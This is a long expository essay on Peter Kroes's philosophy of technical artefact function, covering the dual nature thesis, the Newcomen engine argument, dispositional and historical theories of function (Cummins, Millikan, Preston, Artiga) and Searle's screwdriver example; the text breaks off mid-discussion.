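# Peter Kroes on technical function and design intentions

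## Why an artefact's function cannot be deduced from its structure

A technical artefact, such as a screwdriver, a television set or a steam engine, is a physical object that people make or use for a practical purpose. Each has a function, which is what it is for, and a physical structure, which includes its shape, its composition and the way its parts push on one another. Philosophers of technology disagree about how function and structure are related. They also disagree about whether an artefact gets its function from its physical make-up, its designers' intentions, its users' purposes or the history of things of its type.

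According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, Peter Kroes was born in 1950, trained in engineering physics at Eindhoven, wrote a doctoral thesis on the concept of time in physics, and became professor at Delft University of Technology in 1995. He is known for the view that artefacts have a "dual nature", which he developed in work from a 1998 paper about a steam engine to the 2012 book *Technical Artefacts*.

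### Two descriptions of one object

Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, starts from two ways of describing an artefact. A structural description lists its physical properties and behaviour but leaves out what it is for, while a functional description gives what it is for and treats its physical make-up as a black box. For example, a screwdriver can be described functionally as something to tighten and loosen screws, whatever it is made of. The dual nature thesis is that an artefact is both a physical object and an object with a function, and that its function refers to human purposes. In a follow-up, *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, Kroes argued that if we take away the function in thought, only some kind of physical object remains.

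Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, turned the thesis into a research programme at Delft. They argue that people think of the world in two ways, as made up of physical objects that interact causally and as including agents who represent the world and act in it. In the philosophy of mind, one of these looks superfluous. If brain states explain why an arm goes up, the intention to raise it seems to explain nothing further. Artefacts pose a different problem because both ways of thinking are needed. A pump can work well or badly, which the vocabulary of physics cannot express, but it also needs a physical structure that can raise water, whatever anyone intends.

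Kroes and Meijers left open how an artefact's physical structure and people's intentions fit together. A function's relation to mental states is unclear if it is something added to a physical object, and so is its relation to the object if it exists only in the minds of designers and users. They also complained that philosophers had analysed function almost entirely in biology, even though biologists had taken the notion from designed things.

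### Four tests for a theory of function

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who both worked in the Delft programme, asked what a theory of technical function ought to explain. In *Technical Functions* (2010), they settled on four everyday facts about artefacts, and most later theories have had to account for similar facts.

An artefact's proper function differs from its accidental functions. A chair is for sitting on, though people also stand on chairs to change light bulbs. A car is for transport, though robbers have driven cars through shop fronts. The two kinds of function differ in more than how often each use occurs, since manufacturers write warranties that lapse after improper use. Some effects are not functions at all, such as the noise of a laptop fan, an example from Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*.

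A broken television set still has the function of showing pictures. If its function were whatever it now does, we couldn't call it broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports that many philosophers therefore define malfunction as a mismatch between actual and intended behaviour.

Prototypes are a third test. Artiga points out that Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for joining two edges of cloth, although there were no earlier zippers from which it could have inherited that function. One can also imagine Sundback knowing what an early zipper was for even though it did not yet work.

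Finally, an artefact's function must have some connection to its physical capacities. A pencil cannot function as a laptop computer, and a mad designer who glues matchsticks together intending to build a spacecraft has not built one. Both examples come from Jeroen de Ridder, another member of the Delft group, in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (2006).

It is hard to pass all of these tests together. The zipper that does not yet work and the worn-out light bulb both have a function they cannot perform. Having a function must therefore require less than the capacity to perform it, but more than somebody's hope that the object can. Houkes and Vermaas ask only for "a measure of support" for the claim that the thing has the function. Amulets make even that requirement hard to meet, because most people would agree that a charm against the evil eye is for protection,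 although no object could provide it.

### The Newcomen engine

Engineers routinely move between describing an artefact's function and describing its structure. A design process usually begins with a required function and ends with drawings that specify every part. Kroes holds that the finished design also contains, at least implicitly, what he calls a technological explanation, an account of how the structure will perform the function. This account justifies the design. It differs from the more familiar "functional explanation", which uses a part's function to explain why the part is there, as when someone explains the presence of the heart by saying that it pumps blood.

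Kroes argues that a designer cannot deduce an artefact's structure from its function, despite the slogan "form follows function", because different designs can meet the same requirements. Archaeologists reason in the other direction when they infer from the shape of a stone that early hominids used it as a tool. Their conclusion is a plausible hypothesis rather than a deduction, since one shape may have served several purposes. Before Kroes, the philosopher Michael Polanyi had written that even thorough knowledge of a machine's physics and chemistry "tells us nothing about it as a machine", and the historian of engineering Walter Vincenti had followed him in denying that the laws of nature contain the principle on which a machine works.

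Kroes considered the Newcomen engine, a case in which function seems deducible from structure. The engine was used from about 1712 to drain mines. Its boiler turns water into steam, which takes up far more room than the water did. An operator opens a valve to let steam into the cylinder, and the piston rises, helped by the weight on the pump side. The operator then shuts the valve and injects cold water, which condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushes the piston down, pulling a chain attached to one end of a large beam, and the other end lifts the pump rods. The cycle then repeats.

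Early writers on the engine understood all this. Mårten Triewald, who described it in 1734, mistakenly believed that steam was "nothing but moist air". His mistake did not affect the explanation, which depends only on the observed facts that heated water expands and cooled steam leaves a vacuum.

In the terms of the philosophy of science, the explanans is the set of statements that do the explaining and the explanandum is the statement explained. On the deductive-nomological model of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, the explanandum follows logically from laws of nature and particular facts. For the Newcomen engine, Kroes sets out three ingredients in the explanans:

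1. physical phenomena, such as the expansion of water into steam and the pressure of the atmosphere;
2. the design of the engine, with its boiler, cylinder, piston and great beam;
3. the actions of working it, such as opening and shutting the steam valve.

The fact to be explained is that the engine is a means to move the pump rods up and down. This seems to follow from the engine's structure, together with the phenomena and the actions. If it does, function reduces to structure, in a broad sense of "structure" that includes those phenomena and actions.

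One of the two objections Kroes considers is that the explanans is full of functional words. A piston is a thing intended to enclose steam in a cylinder while remaining movable, and "valve" and "cylinder" are functional words too. If those words have to stay, the deduction derives a function from other functions, which is no reduction. Kroes thinks they can be replaced. The piston can be described by its geometry and material, and the opening of a valve as a change of state in part of the engine. The result would be long and nearly unreadable, but he regards that as only a practical drawback. He assumes that this rewriting is possible and does not carry it out. The operating actions look like the hardest part to rewrite, since *Mechanistic artefact explanation* (de Ridder 2006) argues that artefacts do nothing without human agency, so any account of how they work must mention what people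 do with them. Kroes's argument does not depend on the rewriting being possible, because the reduction fails at once if it is not. By assuming that it is possible, he gives the reduction its best chance.

It fails all the same, because of the explanandum. Kroes separates two statements:

1. The Newcomen engine moves the pump rods up and down.
2. Moving the pump rods up and down is the engine's function.

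The premises of the explanation imply only that the engine causes the rods to move. To say that moving the rods is the engine's function is to make a further claim, that the engine is a means to an end. The moon's motion causes the tides, but nobody infers from this that the moon's function is to make tides.

Suppose now that someone couples the same beam to a flywheel, which turns a shaft that drives spinning machines. The engine has a new function, but the explanans is unchanged. Kroes concludes that if the explanans implied the function, the same premises would imply different functions. The reduction cannot be saved by saying that the engine has both functions, because an engine at a mine with no spinning machines nearby is not for spinning, even though every statement in the explanans is true of it. The inference is therefore invalid, since its premises can be true while its conclusion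 is false. Adding the pump or the flywheel to the description only extends the causal explanation to the raised water or the turning shaft, without stating what the engine is for.

### From function back to structure

Kroes then tries the opposite direction. Given that an engine is to drive a certain kind of pump, an engineer can work out what motion it has to deliver and write that down as a list of physical specifications. Let F(x) mean that x has function F, and let S₁ to Sₙ be the specifications. Suppose, generously, that the step from function to specifications is a logical one:

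F(x) → S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x)

Some other object y meets every specification:

S₁(y), …, Sₙ(y)

An object can have the structure that a function requires without having that function. Inferring the function from the structure is affirming the consequent, the same mistake as reasoning that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. For example, something for driving screws needs a hard, thin edge that fits the slot. A coin may have such an edge, but coins are not for driving screws.

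Kroes's supposition concedes more than he suggests. A Newcomen engine with a cracked cylinder still has the function of driving pumps but no longer delivers the motion they need, so F(x) can be true while some of the S's are false. The implication from F(x) to the S's therefore holds only for engines in working order, unless it is read as stating what an engine *ought* to be like. Malfunction is thus a counterexample to deducing structure from function, just as the coin is to the reverse deduction.

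On Kroes's account, engineers derive a physical phenomenon (here, the motion of the beam) from the structure, and a list of required properties from the function. A design succeeds when the phenomenon matches the list. Because the two derivations start from opposite ends, no single deduction connects structure and function.

### Rules of action

To connect the ends, Kroes proposes a step that is not deductive. Take a causal statement:

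(a) X is the cause of Y.

If people are able to bring X about, they can adopt a rule of action:

(b) To realise Y, see to it that X takes place.

For the engine, the causal statement (a) is "putting the Newcomen engine in operation will cause the pump rods to move up and down", and the rule (b) is "to move the pump rods up and down, put the Newcomen engine in operation". Someone who follows the rule uses the engine as a means to an end, and Kroes writes that the engine acquires a function within that context of action. Structure still matters because the rule is only as reliable as the causal statement it is based on, which depends on the details of the design.

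Kroes worked on the step from (a) to (b) for years. *Coherence of structural and functional descriptions of technical artefacts* (2006) compares explanatory, analogical and practical inference as ways of joining the two descriptions. In *Practical Inference* (2018), Zwart, Franssen and Kroes ask whether sentences of the form "if you want A, and you are in situation B, then you ought to do X" can be true or false, and when inferences to them are deductively valid. The 1998 rule is weaker than such an "ought", because it presents X as one way to get Y, perhaps among many.

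The step from causal facts to function is weak because those facts support many rules of action and give no means of choosing among them. A working Newcomen engine drives pumps, but it also warms the engine house, burns coal and makes noise. The rule "To warm the engine house, put the engine in operation" is as good as the one about pumps, and the other effects yield equally good rules. De Ridder makes the same point with an electric guitar. A guitarist can play licks on it or smash loudspeakers with it, and the rules for both uses are sound, but smashing loudspeakers is not what the guitar is for.

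Kroes can answer that the context determines which rule applies. People at a mine want the water out, so they act on the rule about pump rods. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the purposes of the people at the mine, and a stoker who dries a shirt against the boiler has a purpose too. A context of use shows what someone is using the engine for, but not whether that use is its proper function or an accidental one.

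The proposal also meets the other tests only in part. It ties function to physical capacity, and a prototype that works can have a function from its first use. But a prototype that does not work has no function, because there is no true causal statement about it to turn into a rule. The engine with the cracked cylinder has no function for the same reason. Kroes could base the rule on sound engines of the same type, but he would then have to explain what makes a broken engine one of that type and what the type is for.

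In Kroes's 1998 account, designers' intentions do not yet determine what an artefact is for. He says that an artefact usually embodies a design and that somebody made it to realise a certain function. But he also says that the function "is defined within" the context of use, and he calls it a human or social construction, a position close to John Searle's view that observers assign functions to things. Designers contribute the structure and the technological explanation that justifies it.

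### De Ridder's objection

De Ridder finds in Kroes's work an argument that technological explanations are inherently normative, meaning that they involve claims about what ought to happen. The argument is that an artefact with a proper function ought to behave in certain ways, and a technological explanation accounts for that function, so the explanation must be partly normative too. The word "normative" does not occur in the 1998 paper, though Kroes and Meijers connect function with normative judgement in 2002. Still, it is easy to read the difference between "it moves the rods" and "its function is to move the rods" as the difference between what an artefact does and what it is supposed to do.

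The lesser of De Ridder's two objections is that Kroes refutes only the deductive-nomological model of explanation, which many philosophers had long since given up. To show that technological explanations are a distinct kind, Kroes would also have to show that they don't fit causal, unificationist and pragmatic accounts, and he did not try to do this.

The main problem is that Kroes conflates two projects. One is to state when it is true, or justified, to say that an artefact has a certain proper function. The other is to explain how its physical structure enables it to perform that function. Examining hearts will show how they pump blood, but not that pumping blood is their function. People can also do either task without the other. Most television owners know what the set is for but couldn't explain how it works. An engineer could explain everything an unfamiliar device is able to do without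 knowing its purpose. De Ridder thinks Kroes wanted to get the results of both projects from the materials of the second, which De Ridder calls impossible.

De Ridder's criticism is fair to Kroes's definition of a technological explanation, which does ask for function in terms of structure, but it is less fair to his view of functions. De Ridder writes that Kroes "seems to be thinking" that a proper function could be deduced from an artefact's physical make-up. Kroes spends most of the paper showing that it cannot, and he locates the function in human action on the first page.

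De Ridder's remedy is to "pass the normativity buck" to a theory of functions, which he borrows from Houkes and Vermaas. That theory has to explain why a broken artefact keeps its function, so an explanation of how the artefact works can take the function as given and describe mechanisms. An engineer may break the overall behaviour down into simpler behaviours and assign them to components, as Edison did when he allowed the mouthpiece of his phonograph to take any form that reinforced hissing consonants. Or the engineer may start from the components and their materials and build up to the behaviour of the whole. If the artefact is broken, the same explanation shows how it was supposed to work, which a repairer needs to know to find the fault.

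De Ridder looks for the source of this "ought" mainly in designers' intentions, whereas Kroes had looked to the context of use. He argues that if designers are competent and truthful about what they make, their intentions objectively determine an artefact's proper function, and other people may rely on their word. He allows that a new use can also become standard and confer a proper function. In his example, a car fails to start one morning. The owner is entitled to say that it ought to start, even on the first day and with no past experience of it, because competent engineers built it to provide transport. The owner may also have found that the drone of the engine reliably sends a child to sleep. If the child stays awake one evening, the complaint that the car ought to have worked is much weaker, because it rests only on habit.

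## Dispositions, biological functions and Preston's two kinds of function

Even if an artefact's function does not follow from its structure, it might still be a property of the object, such as a disposition, which shows itself only under certain conditions. A nutcracker in a drawer is still for cracking nuts, just as dry sugar is still soluble. Kroes examined this idea in *Technical Functions as Dispositions* (2001), where he found versions of it in the dominant theories of function and argued that it is wrong in principle.

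### Theories from the philosophy of biology

Philosophers developed these theories largely with organs such as the heart in mind. Larry Wright's analysis of 1973 was meant to cover artefacts too. On his account, "the function of X is Z" means:

1. X is there because it does Z;
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

The heart meets both of Wright's conditions, since it is there because it pumps blood (condition 1) and the pumping results from its being there (condition 2). Wright's difficult case is a dashboard button for the windscreen washer that nobody ever presses, or that doesn't work. He wants to say that the button's function is to work the washer, even though it never does. He therefore relaxes condition 1, so that a thing need only be able to perform its function under appropriate circumstances, and he drops or alters condition 2 for defective buttons. Kroes remarks that this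 comes very close to treating a function as a disposition.

For Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), a function helps to explain what a larger system can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker or machine on it can do some simpler task, and that task is the worker's or machine's function on the line. In general, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, just in case:

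1. x is capable of φ-ing in s;
2. A appropriately and adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to x's capacity to φ in s.

The heart functions as a pump relative to the usual account of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste.

Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, compare functions with fragility. A glass is fragile because of what would happen if something struck it, even if nothing ever does. Similarly, a biological trait has a function just when it gives the creature a propensity that improves its chances of survival in its natural habitat. They suggest extending the theory to artefacts by speaking of a propensity for selection. A structure has a function if people are disposed to select it for its effects. The function depends on what those people have in mind now, which need not match any blueprint that came before the prototype.

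Ruth Millikan's theory, by contrast, relies on history. Kroes does not discuss it in the 2001 paper, but Beth Preston's theory, which he does discuss, builds on it. According to Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has F as a proper function, roughly, if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a reproduction of earlier things that did F, partly because of the properties it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
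2. It is the product of some device that itself has the job of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing things like this one.

Millikan calls the second sort of function "derived". She accepts that if a cosmic accident assembled an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no history. She also distinguishes having a function from functioning as something. A rock can function as a paperweight, and clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but neither has a purpose. She thinks Cummins has explained only functioning as something.

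### The copying machine

To test the comparison with solubility, Kroes uses an analysis of dispositions that Rudolf Carnap published in 1936. Carnap wanted to fix the meaning of words such as "soluble" by means of things that people can observe. Let W(x,t) mean that x is in water at time t, D(x,t) that x dissolves at t, and Sol(x) that x is soluble. The obvious definition is:

Sol(x) = W(x,t) → D(x,t)

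In elementary logic, however, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A brick that has never been in water would therefore count as soluble. Carnap's solution was to replace the definition with two "reduction sentences":

R1: W(x,t) → (D(x,t) → Sol(x))

R2: W(x,t) → (¬D(x,t) → ¬Sol(x))

Something in water is soluble if it dissolves and not soluble if it doesn't. This criterion doesn't determine whether something that never touches water is soluble. If a lump of sugar always stays dry, we have to infer whether it is soluble from what other lumps have done in water.

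Kroes then writes the same pair for a functional term. Let C(x) mean that x is a copying machine, U(x,t) that someone has installed x according to its instructions and is operating it according to its manual, and P(x,t) that x produces copies at t:

R1′: U(x,t) → (P(x,t) → C(x))

R2′: U(x,t) → (¬P(x,t) → ¬C(x))

No single manual covers all copiers, so each has to come with its own. This matters for Kroes's counterexample to R1′, a bureaucracy. Almost any office that follows its prescribed procedures produces copies of documents as a by-product, so under R1′ the whole office would be a copying machine. The heart raises the same problem. If pumping blood as it beats were enough to give the heart the function of pumping, then making a sound as it beats would be enough to give it the function of making a sound. Solubility does not raise this problem, because anything that dissolves in water is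 soluble, whatever else it is doing.

R2′ fails because a copier with a paper jam or a defective switch is still a copying machine, even though it makes no copies however carefully its owner follows the manual. Kroes sees no parallel with the solubility of sugar. If a lump of something stays whole in water, we conclude that it is insoluble, and it would make no sense to say that its solubility was malfunctioning.

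The test gives the disposition theorist an advantage. A manual records what the makers want people to do with the machine, so U(x,t), unlike the condition of being in water, already contains some human purpose. The analysis still fails. Kroes concludes that functions are not dispositions of the same kind as solubility and fragility, and that nobody had yet described a kind of disposition that would work. He does not conclude that every dispositional theory must fail.

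### What a defender could answer

Kroes draws the contrast between sugar and copiers too sharply, because R2 is false of sugar too. A soluble lump will not dissolve in water already saturated with sugar. A defender can reply that the conditions were wrong, and can say the same about a copier with paper stuck in its rollers. This reply doesn't work for the defective switch, because that fault is in the machine itself. If some internal change stopped a lump of sugar from dissolving in any water, the lump would no longer be soluble. The copier with the defective switch has lost the capacity to copy, but its function is still to copy. Kroes's argument from malfunction therefore still holds, but only the defective switch supports it, not the paper jam.

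The defender might try to count a working switch among the "normal conditions" for copying, but Millikan had already objected to this kind of reply. If "normal" means the conditions under which the thing operates properly, the theory is circular, because it was supposed to explain proper operation. Defining "normal" as average also fails. If someone threw all mice but one into outer space, the remaining mouse's main disposition under average mouse conditions would be to explode. Bigelow and Pargetter rely on a "natural habitat", which for an organ includes the other organs around it. A sound kidney in a body with a failing heart keeps its function, because it would help the creature survive if the heart were healthy. But this covers only faults in the kidney's surroundings, since a kidney that has itself stopped working gives the creature no such propensity to survive.

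Disposition theorists have better answers to the bureaucracy example. R1′ is not Cummins's view, since he holds only that attributing a function is "in part" attributing a disposition. On his account, the office's copying would count as a function only relative to a worthwhile analysis of some larger system. He gives little weight to an analysis that explains the body's "circulatory noise" by the noise of the heart, because the heart's capacity to make noise is hardly simpler than the body's or different in kind. Bigelow and Pargetter consider a harder case, in which the sound of the heart helps people survive because doctors use it for diagnosis. They suggest that the sound still has no function, because it is an unavoidable by-product that would be there whether it helped or not. Similarly, people keep a permit office open for the permits rather than for the copying. The bureaucracy is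 therefore a counterexample to Carnap's analysis as applied to functions, but not necessarily to the theories that Kroes was criticising.

Malfunction remains a problem for Cummins, who says that a thing whose function in a system is to pump must be able to pump. In a footnote he allows that, with a designer's intention in mind, one may properly say that a device's function is to prevent accidents even if it cannot do so. He sets this usage aside because natural scientists do not rely on it when they analyse brains and organisms. That is a fair defence of his own project, but it does not answer Kroes's question about artefacts.

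A later proposal by Bence Nanay does separate function from capacity. As Capraru summarises it in *Teleological functional explanations*, an artefact has the function of producing an effect if producing that effect would contribute to its users' goals. The copier with the dead switch therefore has the function of copying, since copies would be useful to its users. But on that wording the office coat stand has the same function, because it would also be useful if it made copies. Some further fact has to explain why only the copier is supposed to copy.

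### Preston's two kinds of function

In a 1998 paper, Preston answered that an artefact can have two kinds of function. Drawing on Cummins, she says its system functions depend on what it can do now within some larger system, regardless of how it gained that ability. Its proper functions depend on what earlier things of its type did that led people to keep reproducing them. For these she draws on Millikan, but leaves out derived functions. Preston's entry *Artifact* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plates. Their proper function is to hold food, but a plate can also serve as a saucer for a potted plant or as a weight to press water out of tofu.

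Preston holds that only proper functions are normative. A thing with a proper function is supposed to do something, so we can say when it is failing to do it. Kroes quotes her description of system function as "resolutely nonjudgmental", because a thing either has the capacity or lacks it. On this view, a tyre that cannot bear a child's weight doesn't function as a swing, but it isn't a malfunctioning swing either.

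*Technical Functions as Dispositions* ends with an objection to this. Kroes points out that a tyre can work well or badly as a swing, and that an orange crate can be a bad chair because it is dangerous to sit on. He concludes that functions of both kinds appear to be inherently normative.

The examples show that people evaluate improvised uses, but evaluation is not enough for malfunction. Copper is a good conductor and rubber a bad one, but this does not make conduction the function of copper. A thing malfunctions only if it keeps its function after losing the capacity to perform it. If a child looking for an old tyre to swing on finds one whose rubber has perished, that tyre is useless as a swing, but it is not a malfunctioning swing, so Preston's distinction holds.

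A better case for Kroes would be a tyre that a parent hangs from a branch as a swing and that splits when the first child sits on it. Most people would say that the swing broke. If they are right, the tyre failed to meet a standard, which would have to come from the parent's purpose because the swing had no history of reproduction. Preston could reply that tyre swings are an old custom and that this parent was copying earlier ones. That is plausible for tyres, but it would not apply to a kind of swing that nobody had made before.

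Kroes also doubts that there is a sharp line between malfunctioning and having no function. If someone takes a car apart piece by piece, there is no definite moment when it goes from being a bad car to not being a car. Every account of function faces this difficulty, and it does not show that the distinction is unreal in clear cases.

### Designers' intentions and the first prototype

Preston denies that a designer's intention establishes a proper function by itself. She argues that intentions have a history too. People form the intention to make plates in cultures that already have plates, and they can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only where there are both plates and potted plants. In her 2013 book, *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, she concludes that purposes and proper functions come from "the self-same social process", so it makes no sense to ask which came first.

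This shows that designers do not invent their purposes from nothing. It does not show that their intentions make no difference to function, since something that is itself caused can still have effects. A more damaging objection is that users have intentions too. The potter intends the plate for food, and the gardener intends it for the flowerpot. If intention were enough to establish a function, both functions would have the same standing, and the difference between proper and accidental function would disappear. An intentionalist therefore has to find a relevant difference between the two intentions.

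There is also evidence that a proper function can arise without the designer intending it. Artiga cites Post-it notes, whose inventor, Spencer Silver, was trying to make a very strong adhesive. Bigelow and Pargetter describe toolmakers who copy the shape of a successful hammer without knowing that the shape gives it balance. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, also calls the appeal to makers' intentions "fatally flawed" and recommends a historical account like Millikan's. But these examples show only that designers' intentions are not *necessary* for a function. They leave open whether an intention is sufficient when a designer makes something new, with no history to appeal to.

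First prototypes are therefore the hardest case for Preston. A new device that works can have a system function at once, and its copies can acquire a proper function if people make them because the original worked. But a new device that does not work has neither kind of function, because it cannot play its part in any system and is not a copy of an earlier device that worked.

Millikan's derived functions would solve the problem. Her standard example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has shown before. The mechanism that produced the shade has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so even this new shade has the function of camouflage. On her view intentions also have a function, which is to bring about what the person intends. If someone sets out to make a can opener on an entirely new principle, the result has the function of opening cans even if it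 never opens one. Preston rejects derived functions. According to her encyclopedia entry, a theorist who does without intentions must then either accept that failed prototypes have no function or bring intentions back just for them.

Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes pressed this point in 2003. They set four requirements for a theory of artefact function, much like the four tests they later published in their book. They divided theories into those that rely on reproduction without intentions and those that rely on intentions without reproduction. They argued that reproduction theories cannot account for the functions of new artefacts, and that only an intentionalist theory could meet all four requirements. They offered one, an early form of the ICE theory. Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that intentionalist theories without reproduction, including theirs, cannot adequately distinguish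 proper from accidental functions. If both sides are right, neither type of theory meets every requirement.

According to Artiga, Preston found it intuitive that artefacts can have what she calls phantom functions, which are functions, like those of amulets, that no artefact of the relevant kind could ever perform. But she thought that no theory could satisfy every intuition, and she gave up the requirement to satisfy this one. A theory can leave out failed prototypes with little loss, because few of them exist and their makers usually throw them away. Amulets are harder to leave out, because they are common and people have reproduced them for centuries, even though none has ever worked.

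By 2013 Preston had changed her mind and proposed a criterion on which phantom functions can be proper functions. Holm, in *The Problem of Phantom Functions* (2017), argues that the new criterion cannot explain why an artefact is *supposed* to do anything, and that it conflicts with Preston's own account of how copies of a prototype acquire their proper functions. If copies gain a proper function because the prototype worked, amulets cannot gain one this way, because they have never worked.

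### One theory for organisms and artefacts?

In 2001 Kroes held that technical and biological functions differ at first sight, because only technical functions implicitly refer to intentional human action. He left open how deep the difference goes, and said that what it means for a thing to have a function may depend on the kind of function. He also thought that the two kinds raise the same problems. He required theories of either kind to distinguish functions from by-products, and used the copying bureaucracy as the technical counterpart to the sound of the heart.

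Domesticated plants and animals make it difficult to separate biological functions sharply from technical ones. Breeders have directed the evolution of roses for centuries, so it is hard to say whether a feature of a modern rose has a biological or a technical function. Several philosophers have tried to cover both domains with one theory. In *Artifacts and organisms*, Longy (2013) asks whether it is enough to combine natural selection for organisms with intentions for artefacts, and argues for a new historical theory instead. Capraru proposes a single condition. A thing's function is to produce some effect if the causal explanation of its origin places it under a norm to produce that effect, and thereby to help its producer reach the states that the producer tends towards, as a homing pigeon tends towards its loft. The thing's precursors must have helped their own producers in the same way.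 A first prototype has no precursors of its own type, so on this theory its precursors would have to be something else, perhaps earlier results of human planning.

Artiga's dual-aspect theory is more modest. It covers only artefacts, but it borrows the idea of reproduction from biology. An effect F is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if and only if:

1. the artefact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because things of that type did F;
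2. some agent with control over the artefact designs it, produces it or intends to use it for F.

A hammer meets both conditions, but meeting one is enough for a marginal function. An amulet meets only the condition about intentions. A totem pole that strengthens a group's identity without anyone intending it to meets only the condition about reproduction. A rock that happens to block the wind meets neither and has no function. Because of the control requirement, a person cannot turn the Eiffel Tower into a giant bird's nest just by thinking of it as one.

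On this theory, Sundback's first zipper had a function from the start, and so does a prototype that fails. But the zipper's function counts as marginal, like that of a coin somebody uses to drive a screw, and intuitively the zipper was *for* joining cloth in a way that the coin is not for driving screws. Artiga can reply that some intentions matter more than others. Sundback designed and made the zipper to join cloth and meant people to use it that way, while only the user means the coin for screws. This is a good reply, but it gives weight to the designer's intentions where there is no history of reproduction, which Preston refused to do.

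The theory also drops the requirement that an artefact's structure give some support to its function. Artiga defends this with the example of homeopathic remedies, which are for curing illness although they contain nothing that could cure it. He adds that people rarely intend anything as absurd as flying to the moon on a tea bag. But De Ridder's mad designer does intend something like that and has full control over the matchsticks, so by Artiga's conditions the glued matchsticks have the function, if only marginally, of travelling through space.

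## How human intentions give an object its function

John Searle gives intentions a larger role than most of these theories do. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he holds that no object has a function until somebody assigns it one. In *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* (2003), Kroes examines what this implies for the screwdriver, one of Searle's own examples.

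Searle divides the features of the world into intrinsic ones, which exist whether or not anyone is conscious of them, and observer-relative ones, which exist only in relation to people's thoughts and purposes. A screwdriver's mass and chemical composition are intrinsic, but its being a screwdriver is observer-relative because it depends on people using it, making it or regarding it as one. Searle still counts it as an objective fact, which anyone can check. He contrasts screwdrivers, which work because of their physical structure whatever other people think, with banknotes, which work as money only as long as people collectively accept them. Almost any object could do the same job as a banknote.

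On Searle's account, a thing is a screwdriver only if somebody uses, makes or regards it as one. Kroes asks what would be enough to make it one. Searle comes closest to an answer when he remarks that we have no "metaphysical doubts" about whether something is really a screwdriver, because its "sheer physical features" enable it to function as one. But a coin that fits the slot of a screw has such features too, and Searle says in a footnote that coins are definitely not screwdrivers.

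Turning screws only in some settings doesn't distinguish a coin from a screwdriver. A carpenter's screwdriver is useless for repairing a tiny mechanism, but it is still a screwdriver. If being a screwdriver depended on the setting, it would also no longer be an objective fact about the object, which Searle wants it to be.

One could say instead that the coin is not a screwdriver because its designers meant it to be a coin. Kroes asks why designers' intentions should count for more than those of users or producers, a question that also underlies Preston's case against designers. He gives no answer, but he argues that if designers' intentions counted for more only by accident, the connection between an artefact's proper function and its physical make-up would be accidental too, which engineers would find hard to believe.

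One answer within that limit is that designers choose a structure so that it will perform the function, while users work with a structure that already exists. Somebody gave the screwdriver a hard, narrow tip so that it would turn screws, but nobody gave the coin its thin edge for that reason. This explains the easy cases but is less help with an artefact that its designers shaped for one purpose and everybody has since used for another.

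### When a screwdriver stops being one

Kroes also argues that Searle's account of technical functions makes intentions unnecessary. Suppose the right physical features are enough to give an object the function of driving screws. Leaving faults aside, they are also necessary, so "X has the function of driving screws" is true of exactly the same objects as "X has a structure that will drive screws under certain conditions". The word "screwdriver" would then be shorthand for a physical disposition, and nobody would need to assign a function.

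Explaining malfunction again requires reference to intentions. A screwdriver can wear down until it is a bad screwdriver and eventually not a screwdriver at all, like the car that someone takes apart piece by piece. Kroes doubts that we can first establish as a plain fact whether an object is a screwdriver and then separately judge how good it is. To say that something can function as a screwdriver is to say that it can do so adequately, which is already a judgement against a norm.

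Kroes's argument would still hold if an engineer replaced "adequately" with a number, such as the torque that the tip must transmit before it slips. Whether an object passes would then be a purely physical question, but the number would still depend on what people want to do with screws. The argument's conclusion is weaker than Searle's thesis, however. It shows that human purposes set the standard for being a screwdriver, but does not show that anyone has to assign a function to each particular screwdriver.

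### Ascribing a function and assigning one

In the two-part paper *Theories of Technical Functions*, Kroes (2010) argued that philosophers had failed to distinguish two things that people do with functions. He took the distinction from Sven Ove Hansson's *Defining Technical Function* (2006). When Hansson tells a friend that an object in his violin case is a shoulder rest, he expresses a belief about what the object is for. Kroes calls this a function ascription, which is true or false. When someone decides to start using a cushion as a shoulder rest, that person gives the cushion a new function. Kroes calls this a function assignment, which succeeds or fails.

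Most philosophers who write about artefacts hold that functions depend on minds. According to Kroes, this view appeals to them partly because it lets them avoid saying that a lump of metal has ends of its own. They usually say that people "ascribe" functions to things. Kroes argues that functions can depend on minds in this way only if people assign them, rather than merely believe that things have them. A belief is meant to fit the world as it already is, so it cannot make the world that way. An archaeologist who digs up an unfamiliar tool may work out what it was for, but the tool got its function from its makers and users, perhaps without their having any interest in theorising about it. An assignment is an act, and acts can create things, as when people create a firm by signing documents.

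Sometimes the same person does both. The inventor of the first corkscrew assigns it a function when she makes it, and ascribes that function to it when she tells people what it is. According to Kroes, knowing what she assigned may not guarantee that she is right about the function, because that depends on what an assignment requires. If it requires other people's agreement, her word would not settle what the corkscrew's function is, and Robinson Crusoe could not have created a new kind of artefact alone on his island.

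Kroes also distinguishes being "for φ-ing" from being "a φ-er", where φ stands for any activity. While someone turns a screw with a coin, the coin is for driving screws, but it is not a screwdriver. Kroes assumes that every φ-er is for φ-ing. He sets aside possible exceptions such as model boats, which are arguably boats although they are not for carrying people or goods.

A theory of function can be epistemic or ontological. An epistemic theory states when a person is justified in believing that X is for φ-ing, or that X is a φ-er. An ontological theory states what must be true for X to have that property. Kroes gives two examples of ontological theories, at opposite extremes. The first is a simplified version of Cummins's view, which mentions only capacities, not intentions.

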